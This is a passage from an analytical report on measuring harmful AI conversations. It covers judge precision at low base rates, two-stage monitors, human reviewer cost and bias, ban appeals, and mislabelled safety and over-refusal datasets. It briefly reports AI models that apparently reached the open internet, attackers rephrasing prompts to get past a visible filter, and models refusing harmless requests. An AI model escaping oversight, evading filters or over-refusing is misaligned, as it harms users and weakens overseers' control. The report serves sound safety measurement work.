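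Whether those extra flags are worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful conversation is 500 times as bad as checking a harmless one, it makes sense to check any conversation with more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. A developer may therefore choose a precision below 1% on purpose. The same setting would work badly for a filter that blocks responses, because each false flag would deny a user an answer. Blocking also gives attackers feedback that silent flags don't. When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live filter, according to 凤凰网, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and rephrase it.

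Pospisil (2026) argues in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering* that language-model judges often return only a label, with no score to adjust, and that there is no reason to trust the confidence they report when prompted for it. These judges also have no information about how common harm is in the material they classify. Pospisil suggests using the judge's output as one input to a simple statistical model, such as a logistic regression, which a developer can fit to human labels.

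A model that estimates the probability of harm is easy to adjust for rarity. Suppose a developer fits it to a set that is half harmful, and it correctly gives a conversation a 99% chance of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. In live traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. The new odds are therefore 99 to 9,999, a chance of about 1%. A rule of flagging conversations above 90% would mean something very different in the two settings.

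### Adding a second check

Running a slower, more careful judge only on what a first judge flags can remove false flags with little extra compute. OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology and cybersecurity works this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic also used two stages to search its records for models that had reached the open internet. Across 481 million transcripts, a single judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 4.8 million.

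If a second judge with a sensitivity of 90% checks the 10,077 flags from the first example, it keeps about 70 of the 78 harmful conversations. If it also wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones, 100 false flags remain, and the precision rises from 0.77% to 41%. The second judge multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful by its own s/f, here 0.90/0.01, or 90.

But this second ratio has to come from conversations that the first judge flagged, and those are unusual. A thriller scene about a poisoning or a nurse's question about lethal doses is harmless but looks harmful, which is why the first judge flagged it. The second judge may well make the same mistake. Its false-positive rate could be 1% on ordinary traffic and far higher on these:

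| Share of first-stage false flags that the second judge keeps | False flags left | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 41% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.6% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.7% |

In the last row, the second judge repeats all of the first judge's false flags and misses eight harmful conversations that the first judge caught, so adding it makes the result slightly worse. A developer should therefore test the second judge on conversations the first judge flagged, because a random sample of traffic would contain too few of these difficult cases to show the problem.

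Requiring both judges to flag a conversation catches only 70% of harmful ones. Accepting a flag from either judge would catch more, but it would also include every false flag from each judge.

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises a related worry about having a model check itself. A prompt that persuades Claude to help with something harmful may also persuade it that helping was fine. A small outside moderation model understands less of the conversation, but it hasn't taken part in it. O'Shei expects companies to use both kinds of check, which seems sensible because they should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

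### What production filters have achieved

False-positive rates far below 1% are possible. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content, which Claude generates from a written list of rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The successor, a two-stage system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of production traffic.

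These rates are shares of all traffic, so they include any harmful requests that the filters correctly stopped. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, they are close to the false-positive rates, and slightly too high if anything. They also limit precision. Suppose 100 conversations in a million should be blocked. At 0.38%, the filters block about 3,800 conversations, so even if they caught all 100, precision would be only about 2.6%. At 0.05%, they block 500, and precision could reach 20%. The newer system would interrupt ordinary users much less often, but at least four in five of the conversations it blocked would still be harmless.

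### Precision on a balanced test

Moderation tests usually contain far more harm than live traffic does, which makes precision look better than it will be in use. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot had misbehaved in public. They wrote a safe version of each by correcting the chatbot's replies, so exactly half of the set is unsafe. They ran ten moderation systems on all 136 conversations.

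The false-positive rate in their results table is the number of false positives divided by all flags, which is one minus precision. The rates below are the number of false positives divided by the 68 safe conversations. The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to traffic in which 1% of conversations are unsafe.

| System | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged | Precision on the test | Precision at 1% unsafe |
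|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% | 60% | 1.5% |
| LangChain evaluator | 69% | 12% | 85% | 5.6% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% | 54% | 1.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% | 67% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1.5% | 97% | 25% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% | 71% | 2.4% |
| Mistral Moderation | 43% | 28% | 60% | 1.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% | 67% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% | 100% | unknown |
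| Perspective | 10% | 0% | 100% | unknown |

The two systems with perfect precision missed about nine in ten unsafe conversations. LLM Guard caught the most but flagged half of the safe ones. Catching more unsafe conversations didn't always mean flagging more safe ones, since Lakera did worse than the LangChain evaluator on both counts.

Zero false positives in only 68 safe conversations is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4.3%. At that rate, OpenAI's moderation system would have a precision of about 3% when 1% of traffic is unsafe, so the 100% figure is very weak evidence of its precision in live use. Azure's 25% figure is based on a single false positive and is nearly as uncertain.

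The set is harder than normal traffic in some ways and easier in others. Every safe conversation is a corrected version of a real failure and often still contains a provocative question, so false-positive rates on everyday chat should be lower. But for systems that can't handle whole conversations, the researchers checked both sides of the unsafe conversations and only the chatbot's side of the safe ones. A system could therefore get credit for flagging a nasty user message in an unsafe conversation without a penalty for flagging the same message in the safe version. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a moderation system can hardly detect without access to the facts.

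Le Jeune and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models, giving them the dataset's list of hazards. GPT-4o flagged 90% of unsafe conversations and 7% of safe ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 88% and 4%. Both did better than nearly all of the specialised systems, but if only 1% of conversations were unsafe, only about 11% of those GPT-4o flagged and 17% of those Claude flagged would be unsafe.

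### Precision in live use

OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material in November 2026, and its model card (OpenAI, 2026) is a useful example of measurement. The card has separate sections for offline tests on a fixed set of images and online evaluation on images from live use, as well as a section on how to understand precision in the online evaluation.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second finding follows from the first. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision (the share of flagged images that contain abuse) rises by a factor of 1/0.52,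 or about 1.9. This ratio doesn't give the precision itself, which could have gone from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%.

Companies that tried the classifier early gave absolute figures. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure counts confirmed images above a high threshold, while the second counts bans. But even with the same threshold and definition, a difference in prevalence alone could produce a gap this large. A precision of 72% means the odds that a flag is correct are about 2.6 to 1, and a precision of 25% means they are 1 to 3. The same classifier would produce both if abusive images were about eight times rarer at the second company.

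Precision in live use also doesn't measure how much the classifier misses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, on the labelled test images in OpenAI's card, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people and 84.5% to 90.3% of those tagged as showing the other racial groups.

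## What human review costs and how far it can be trusted

The cost of having people read flags is a product of four numbers:

cost = flags × hours per item × reviewers per item × hourly cost.

The judge in the previous section has a false-positive rate of 1% and flags 10,077 conversations per million. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each, reading them all takes about 504 hours and costs about $12,600 at $25 an hour. Having three reviewers read each one takes about 1,512 hours and costs about $37,800. Only 78 of the flagged conversations are harmful, so the developer pays for about six and a half hours of reading per harmful conversation, or more than 19 hours with three reviewers.

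The three minutes and the $25 are assumptions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured median of two minutes for a rater to read a chatbot conversation of up to five turns and answer 16 safety questions about it. At that speed, reviewing 10,077 flags would take 336 hours of work if one person reviews each flag and 1,008 hours if three do. Reviewing a long session with an agent would take far longer.

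*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) cites a commercial labelling service that charges $0.08 per item, roughly 100 times what a language model costs. At that price, the whole batch would cost about $806. But if a reviewer earns $25 an hour, $0.08 pays for only about 12 seconds of work, which is too little time to read a conversation carefully.

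Calling a third reviewer only when the first two disagree takes less reviewer time than having all three check every flag. The verdict always matches a three-way majority vote, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If the first two disagree on 15% of flags, the 1,512 hours fall to about 1,083. Ziegler and colleagues labelled their fan-fiction sentences this way.

Daily exposure to harmful material can also cause reviewers emotional distress and severe psychological trauma, according to *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022). Assigning three reviewers to each flag raises the number of times someone reads a harmful conversation from 78 to 234. An automated filter that removes false flags saves hours, but reviewers still have to read the harmful conversations, which then fill more of each working day.

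Blurring images or turning them grey can lower the burden on reviewers without reducing their accuracy. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a similar system that softens hateful comments before moderators read them. Moderators in the paraphrasing and revealing groups caught slightly more hate speech, so the softer wording at least didn't hide the violations.

Exposure to false claims can also distort reviewers' judgement. In an experiment with 199 people at a content moderation company, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) found that moderators became more likely to believe false claims they had seen at work (*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*). A reviewer who has read the same medical myth many times may therefore become worse at judging it.

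### Combining a model with reviewers

Thomas and colleagues at Google set out five ways to combine a language model with human reviewers. They tested the first four on 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already labelled, and the fifth in a live review queue. Of the 50,000 comments, 40,000 broke a rule on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment or election misinformation, and 10,000 broke none.

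| Design | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Removes clearly permitted comments before people see them | Removed 85% to 99% of permitted comments while keeping 95% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on clear violations without waiting for a person | Caught 49% to nearly 100% of violations at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Replaces the reviewers | Matched their verdicts on 90% to 98% of comments |
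| Validation | Asks for another reviewer when it disagrees with the first | Disagreed on 7.4% of comments |
| Assistance | Highlights words that may break a rule | Raised reviewers' recall by 9 points and precision by 11 |

The test had equal numbers of violating and permitted comments for each policy, which makes rapid escalation in particular look more precise than it would be where violations are rare. On harassment, the model caught 49% of violations at 95% precision, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. If only 1% of comments were harassment, precision would be about 17%, and the system would act against five permitted comments for every violation it caught.

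A live test of pre-filtering used the natural mix of user reports, about 90% of which were wrong. Over 30 days, the model and the usual reviewers both classified a random sample of 2,700 reports, and the model's classifications did not affect users. The model could have removed 41.5% of the reports while keeping 95.1% of the real violations.

The filter would spare reviewers about 1,120 reports, including about 13 real violations. With the same error rates on the 10,077 flags, it would save about 228 of the 504 hours and miss about four of the 78 harmful conversations. It would probably do worse in practice, because a judge has already selected those flags as looking harmful, whereas users report all sorts of things.

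To test validation, the researchers re-read 400 of the comments on which the model and the original reviewer disagreed. Depending on the policy, they sided with the model in 34% to 49% of cases and with the reviewer in 43% to 52%. The rest lacked context. One comment that the reviewer had passed used "88" as a Nazi code. The researchers weren't trained reviewers, but these figures suggest that comments on which the model and the reviewer disagree are worth a second reading. Validation can't find mistakes that the model and the reviewer share.

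Reviewers were more accurate with highlights but not measurably faster. The same volunteers judged more than 500 items without highlights over two weeks, then more than 500 with highlights over the next two, so part of the gain could come from something else that changed between the periods. Highlights may also lead reviewers to agree with the model. This is a serious drawback for a residual count, because correcting for a judge's mistakes requires human labels that don't depend on the judge.

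Anthropic relies heavily on automated filtering when it monitors how its own staff's AI agents behave. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an automated second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. Even at an hour each, reading them would take little more than one person's working week. But the 50 cases can't be read as a count of misbehaviour, because the monitors check all of some kinds of traffic and as little as 0.02% of others, and the filter presumably discards some real cases too.

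### Why reviewers disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 prompts and responses. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful, which is the label most needed for counting the harmful outputs that remain. A refusal is fairly easy to recognise, but judging harm depends on what a policy counts as harmful, and most policies leave that partly to the reader.

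*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Kappa varied by language and country, from 0.39 in one English-speaking country to 0.79 in the language with the most agreement, so a developer who measures its reviewers' reliability only in English can't assume the same reliability in other languages.

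When harm is rare, raw agreement is as misleading for human reviewers as for automated judges. In the same study, annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam more than 97% of the time, yet kappa was lower than for adult content, partly because scams were rare. For example, if two reviewers each mark 2% of items as scams and agree on 97% of all items, kappa is only about 0.23.

Missing context causes some of the disagreement. When Thomas and colleagues re-labelled 100 comments that Google's reviewers had permitted, they thought 8 broke a rule and couldn't decide on another 15. "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" could be a threat or advice about a video game. Unlike Google's reviewers, the researchers hadn't seen the page around each comment. A reviewer who sees one response without the rest of the conversation has the same difficulty.

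Expertise makes a larger difference. For one part of DICES, 104 people each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert called the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. The experts therefore counted about 91 more unsafe conversations than the crowd did.

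Part of that gap comes from the voting rule. About a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation that 40% of raters call unsafe counts as safe under a majority vote. The experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they presumably know the borderline rules better. Expert labels seem better for counting policy violations, and crowd ratings for counting responses that ordinary users would find harmful. Experts don't always agree with one another either, as OpenAI found with its clinicians.

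Reviewers' backgrounds also affect their ratings. Aroyo and colleagues cite research in which African American and LGBTQ raters rated toxicity significantly differently from raters in neither group. If one reviewer in ten recognises a slur, three randomly chosen reviewers deciding by majority vote will nearly always miss it.

### Turning several opinions into one label

A majority vote works well against careless mistakes. If each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But the base-rate problem applies to people too. Among the 10,077 flags, the majority would correctly confirm about 76 of the 78 harmful conversations and wrongly confirm about 280 of the 9,999 harmless ones. The developer would report 356 harmful conversations, more than four times the true number.

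With reviewers who are right 99% of the time, the majority would wrongly confirm only about three harmless flags. A good team could come close to this, because many harmless flags are easy to dismiss. But reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous flags, and on those, extra votes make the labels more consistent without making them more correct. Suppose 200 of the harmless flags are so ambiguous that each reviewer has a 60% chance of calling them harmful. One reviewer would wrongly confirm about 120 of them, and a majority of three about 130.

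An expert can settle such cases if the policy has an answer. This takes the least expert time when the expert reads only the items the first reviewers disagreed about, but then nobody checks for mistakes that all the reviewers made. Rao and colleagues partly deal with this in WildGuard. They took the majority label and discarded items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. They then ran GPT-4 on everything and re-read the items where its label differed from the majority's. Discarding the disputed items makes a cleaner test set, but in a count of residual harm it would remove the cases that are hardest to judge.

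A developer can also weight reviewers by reliability. If a reviewer is right with probability a on both harmful and harmless items, the standard weight is ln(a / (1 − a)). An expert who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The expert outvotes two such reviewers, whose weights add up to 1.70. A "harmful" verdict from the expert alone multiplies the odds of harm by 19, so for a typical flag in this batch they rise from 78 to 9,999 to about 0.15, a 13% chance of harm. The expert would need to be much more than 95% accurate on harmless flags for a single "harmful" verdict to be conclusive.

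The weights are only as reliable as the estimates of each reviewer's accuracy. The safest way to estimate accuracy is to mix items with carefully established answers into the normal work without telling reviewers which they are. Comparing each reviewer with the majority takes less work, but it lowers the weight of a reviewer who disagrees because only they know the slang. Aroyo and colleagues used the bluntest form of weighting, removing 19 of 123 raters entirely for signs such as suspiciously fast work or giving the same answer for every conversation.

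### How rarity changes reviewers' judgement

Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on how often they see real harm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in many other search tasks, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

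People searching for many kinds of target are most likely to miss the rarest kinds. In a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a reviewer who sees fraud every day and a weapons recipe once a year could be more likely to miss the recipe.

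Tiredness and boredom probably contribute to missed rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most missed rare targets to wandering attention. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of common targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection. This remedy also increased false alarms.

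Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Neither warning people nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this. Similar experiments used threatening faces and research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, people rejected ambiguous ones they would have accepted before.

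Feedback may explain why the two effects differ. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The same people became stricter about what counted as blue when they learned after each dot whether they were right, and looser when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, and only their threshold for calling a dot blue changed. With feedback, people can see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, whereas without it they may notice only that they keep answering "not blue".

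The evidence that reviewers widen their definitions is weaker than the evidence that they miss rare targets. Lyu and colleagues reproduced the widening for both shapes and colours. But FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a call for collaborators on further replications, mentions a student who failed to replicate the dot study online. Clearer Thinking also failed to replicate a related study of body size, which it attributes to showing participants too few ambiguous bodies. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that the effect appeared for women's bodies but not for men's, which suggests that it depends on the subject being judged.

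These experiments used dots, bodies and X-rays rather than chatbot transcripts, so their numbers don't carry over directly, but the direction of each bias is clear enough. Suppose safety fine-tuning cuts the harmful conversations in a sample from 1,000 to 100, a true reduction of 90%, and the sample also has 1,000 borderline but harmless conversations.

| Reviewers' behaviour | Count before | Count after | Apparent reduction |
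|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No mistakes | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Misses rise from 7% to 30% | 930 | 70 | 92% |
| Borderline cases called harmful rise from 5% to 15% | 1,050 | 250 | 76% |

Reviewers who miss rare cases make the remaining harm look 30% smaller than it is, while reviewers who widen the definition of harm make it look two and a half times as large and hide part of the improvement. Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right seem more prone to widening the definition, at least when they judge one short item at a time. Looking for a single bad step in a long agent transcript is closer to Wolfe's search task. A developer can measure how far the definition has drifted by mixing old conversations into new batches and checking whether they get the same labels.

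### Appeals and overturned bans

Companies sometimes publish figures that look like error rates for their reviewers and classifiers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans amount to 10.6% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans, but neither percentage is the false-positive rate.

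The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that Anthropic banned. To calculate it, we would need to know how many innocent accounts there were. If there were 100 million, and all 42,000 overturned bans were mistakes but no other bans were, the rate would be about 0.04%.

The 0.4% is the share of bans that were wrong only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. But only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Some innocent users may not have known they could appeal, or may have opened an account elsewhere. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people lost their accounts by mistake. This estimate is probably too high, since someone who runs many spam accounts has little reason to appeal, but it is consistent with the published totals. Appeal decisions can also be wrong, and some appeals may concern bans from before January.

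The number of bans also doesn't measure how many people sent harmful prompts. Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which countries it serves. A user who breaks only the country rules may never have sent a harmful prompt, and one person may hold many accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, but *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that the term needs a more precise meaning. In its Facebook example, about 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech, so a system that never flagged anything would be about 99.8% accurate. A platform could also report the share of its removals that were not overturned on appeal, which would look excellent if few users appealed. A regulator would learn much more from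 precision and sensitivity, reported with the sampling method and the source of the correct labels, than from either figure.

### Police referrals

A wrong ban can usually be reversed, but a wrong report to the police can end in an arrest, and failing to report a real threat can end in deaths. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two recent referrals, drawing on reports in The San Francisco Standard, Gizmodo and The Next Web.

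On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned his account. He said he had been joking. By September 4, police had not arrested or charged him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, people at Anthropic read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

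Both messages were plainly threats, so three reviewers would probably have agreed on the label. But reviewers often can't tell from a transcript whether the writer meant it. Suppose one in 200 people who write such a message intends to act. Reporting all 200 would send police after 199 people who don't, but if nobody is reported, the one who does remains free to attack. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's policies give no threshold for deciding when to report. Reviewers may not learn much from the outcomes either, because when police step in early, a prevented attack can look the same as a joke.

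## How harmless prompts labelled harmful distort safety datasets

A harmless prompt flagged by mistake takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. If it is then labelled "harmful" in a dataset, it can affect every model that a developer tests or trains on that data.

Suppose a developer builds a collection of harmful prompts by running a judge over 100,000 prompts from live traffic and keeping those it labels harmful. Of the 100,000 prompts, 2% are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful prompts and 2,940 of the 98,000 harmless ones, so 62% of the 4,740 prompts in the collection are harmless.

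Nearly all the wrong labels are in the harmful class, which safety tests and refusal training use. The labels look much better as a whole, since 96.9% of the 100,000 are right and only 200 of the 95,260 prompts labelled harmless are harmful. Careful review removes most of the harmless prompts from the harmful class. If a reviewer who is right 97% of the time rereads the 4,740 prompts labelled harmful, 1,746 harmful and 88 harmless ones remain, so about 5% of the remaining prompts are still harmless.

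### How wrong labels get in

Real judges can do much worse than this on hard cases. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares judges with human labels on borderline responses. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8% of the responses that humans had labelled harmless, and the older GPT-4o mini flagged 58.1%. The human labels were themselves partly one person's opinion, because the two annotators disagreed on 29 responses and one designated annotator's label was used for those.

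Some researchers replace a dataset's human labels with a model's. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses a Granite Guardian model to relabel its data, including BeaverTails, a widely used public set of questions and answers on harmful topics. Relabelling applies one policy to all the data but introduces the model's mistakes. In the RealHarm test described earlier, Granite Guardian flagged a quarter of the safe conversations. WildGuardMix uses both models and people. According to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), moderation models filtered its prompts, and people then verified or changed the labels.

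Keyword matching is a cruder way to label data, and *Protect* (2025) blames it for high rates of both false positives and false negatives in many public safety datasets. People who label data also react to individual words. In BeaverTails, *CourtGuard* (2026) found "unsafe" labels on a description of foxglove that mentions its toxicity and on an explanation of why a pellet gun hurts more than a BB gun.

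Annotators may also judge the wrong part of a conversation. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple, readable set of rules to each annotator's labels for the 350 DICES conversations. Annotators were supposed to rate only the chatbot, but some had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely.

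Sound labels can become wrong when someone converts them to another format. One Anthropic dataset records which of two conversations is more harmless. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both or neither could be harmful. A classifier trained on the result was right 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Civil Comments scores each of about two million online comments by the share of annotators who called it harmful. Zhu and colleagues counted any comment scoring 0.1 or higher as a threat, so one annotator in ten could be enough.

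Later datasets may make an inherited labelling mistake look better supported. *GLiGuard* keeps the human safety labels of WildGuardTrain unchanged. It gives GPT-4.1 the text and label of each item labelled unsafe, and GPT-4.1 must choose one of 14 harm categories. A harmless question about foxglove that was mislabelled unsafe might be categorised as self-harm. *ThinkGuard* (2025) used language models to write critiques explaining the BeaverTails labels, so a wrong label could gain a written justification.

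### What 50 wrong labels do to a test

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts labelled harmful in a test are actually harmless. The model gives harmful help on 0.5% of the other 950, or about five, and rightly answers the 50 harmless ones. If every answer counts as a failure, the test records about 55 failures, a rate of 5.5%.

Let e be the share of prompts that are harmless, r the true failure rate on the harmful ones, and a the share of the harmless ones that the model answers. Then

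measured rate = (1 − e) × r + e × a.

If fine-tuning cuts the true rate r from 2% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls from 6.9% to 5.5%. The measured rate drops by only about a fifth, although the true rate drops by three quarters. The difference in percentage points is nearly right, 1.4 instead of 1.5, but the measured level and proportional change are badly misleading.

The developer could also improve the score by making the model worse. Suppose another model fails on 2% of the harmful prompts and refuses 40 of the 50 harmless ones. Its 19 real failures and its answers to the other 10 harmless prompts count as 29 failures, a rate of 2.9%, so it looks almost twice as safe as the model whose true rate is 0.5%.

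Random label errors would distort comparisons less than errors that depend on the score. In an audit of safety tests for models that read images and text, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) shows that randomly swapping a share ε of the labels multiplies the measured gap by 1 − 2ε on average. With 10% of labels swapped, a gap of ten points would shrink to eight. Errors that depend on the score could enlarge the gap instead. The harmless prompts in a "harmful" set are rarely random, since they tend to be the ones that an over-cautious model refuses.

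Grading whether the response gives harmful help, instead of whether the model refused, removes most of the distortion, because the judge should pass the answers to the 50 harmless prompts. With a perfect judge, the measured rate falls from 1.9% to 0.48%, which is the correct proportional change and very close to the correct level. If the judge wrongly flags five of the 50 answers, the measured rate falls from 2.4% to about 1%.

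*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sorted replies into "refused" and "answered" by matching stock phrases, then had an outside language model read a sample. Of 45 "answered" replies to reworded harmful prompts, only four gave harmful help, so counting answers would have overstated the harm elevenfold. All the prompts in this sample were harmful, and including harmless prompts labelled harmful would have widened the gap further. Phrase matching also missed harm. When the prompts used persuasion, only 17 of 39 replies sorted as refusals were true refusals.

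A response's grade must not depend on the prompt's label. *CourtGuard* combines the WildGuard classifier's separate verdicts, counting a response as unsafe if WildGuard labels the response harmful, or if it labels the prompt harmful and the model complied. Under that rule, when WildGuard mislabels a harmless prompt as harmful, answering it counts as a failure.

### What models and filters learn from wrong labels

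Refusal training teaches a model to imitate refusals to prompts labelled harmful. If a developer used the 4,740 unreviewed prompts from the example, 62% of them would teach the model to refuse harmless requests. These would mostly be requests that look harmful, because those are the ones the judge mislabelled.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless request that looks harmful. Safety training can make a model refuse more of these requests even when every label is correct, and labelling them harmful directly trains the model to refuse them.

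A filter can learn the same mistake without anyone noticing. A filter that reproduced the judge's 100,000 labels exactly would score 100% on a test labelled by the same judge, even though 62% of its flags would be wrong. If the developer then used those flags to train the next filter, it would learn the same mistake.

Labelling errors seem to affect filters for rare harms most. Zhu and colleagues trained small classifiers on original labels and on labels that an algorithm had cleaned, then tested both on items where the two sets of labels agreed. On BeaverTails, which has many examples of both classes, cleaning raised accuracy only from 91.6% to 92.1%. On Civil Comments, where harmless comments outnumber harmful ones roughly ten to one, it raised the F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) for detecting threats from 38% to 51%. The test left out disputed items, so it provides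 little evidence about the hardest cases.

### Over-refusal tests

Most over-refusal tests are modelled on XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts that sound harmful, along with unsafe ones for contrast. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) credits XSTest with identifying that a main cause of false refusals is models reacting to particular words instead of to the request. OR-Bench (2025) extended the approach to 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

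Current models do very well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal tests and found that the classic sets leave little room for improvement. Claude Fable 5.1's low refusal rates on harmless prompts are consistent with this. Filters also do fairly well. On 180 XSTest items with audited labels, Llama Guard 4 was right 94% of the time and WildGuard 97%, according to *CourtGuard*.

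Specialised requests are harder to judge. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. Telling a model that a request came with legal authority made it refuse more, the opposite of what a prosecutor would want. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts and 15 prompts that a model should refuse. It argues that the refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly. The 15 extra prompts help to show why, because a model that answers every research prompt gets a perfect score on over-refusal even if it also answers the prompts it should refuse.

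Over-refusal tests can contain the opposite error, harmful prompts labelled harmless, so a model loses points for refusing correctly. Few developers will check all 80,000 OR-Bench labels by hand. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead used a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts and counted both direct and indirect refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals on a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a response that moralises or ends the conversation. A model that leaves out one detail and helps with the rest therefore scores better than one that lectures the user.

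### What audits have found

Zhu and colleagues audited eleven sets of labels with an algorithm that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the most similar texts and compares their labels. The algorithm estimates how common wrong labels are from how often similar texts share a label, then changes the labels that least match those of similar texts. It changed 6.16% of labels on average. It estimated that 15.4% of the safe question-answer pairs in BeaverTails had an "unsafe" label.

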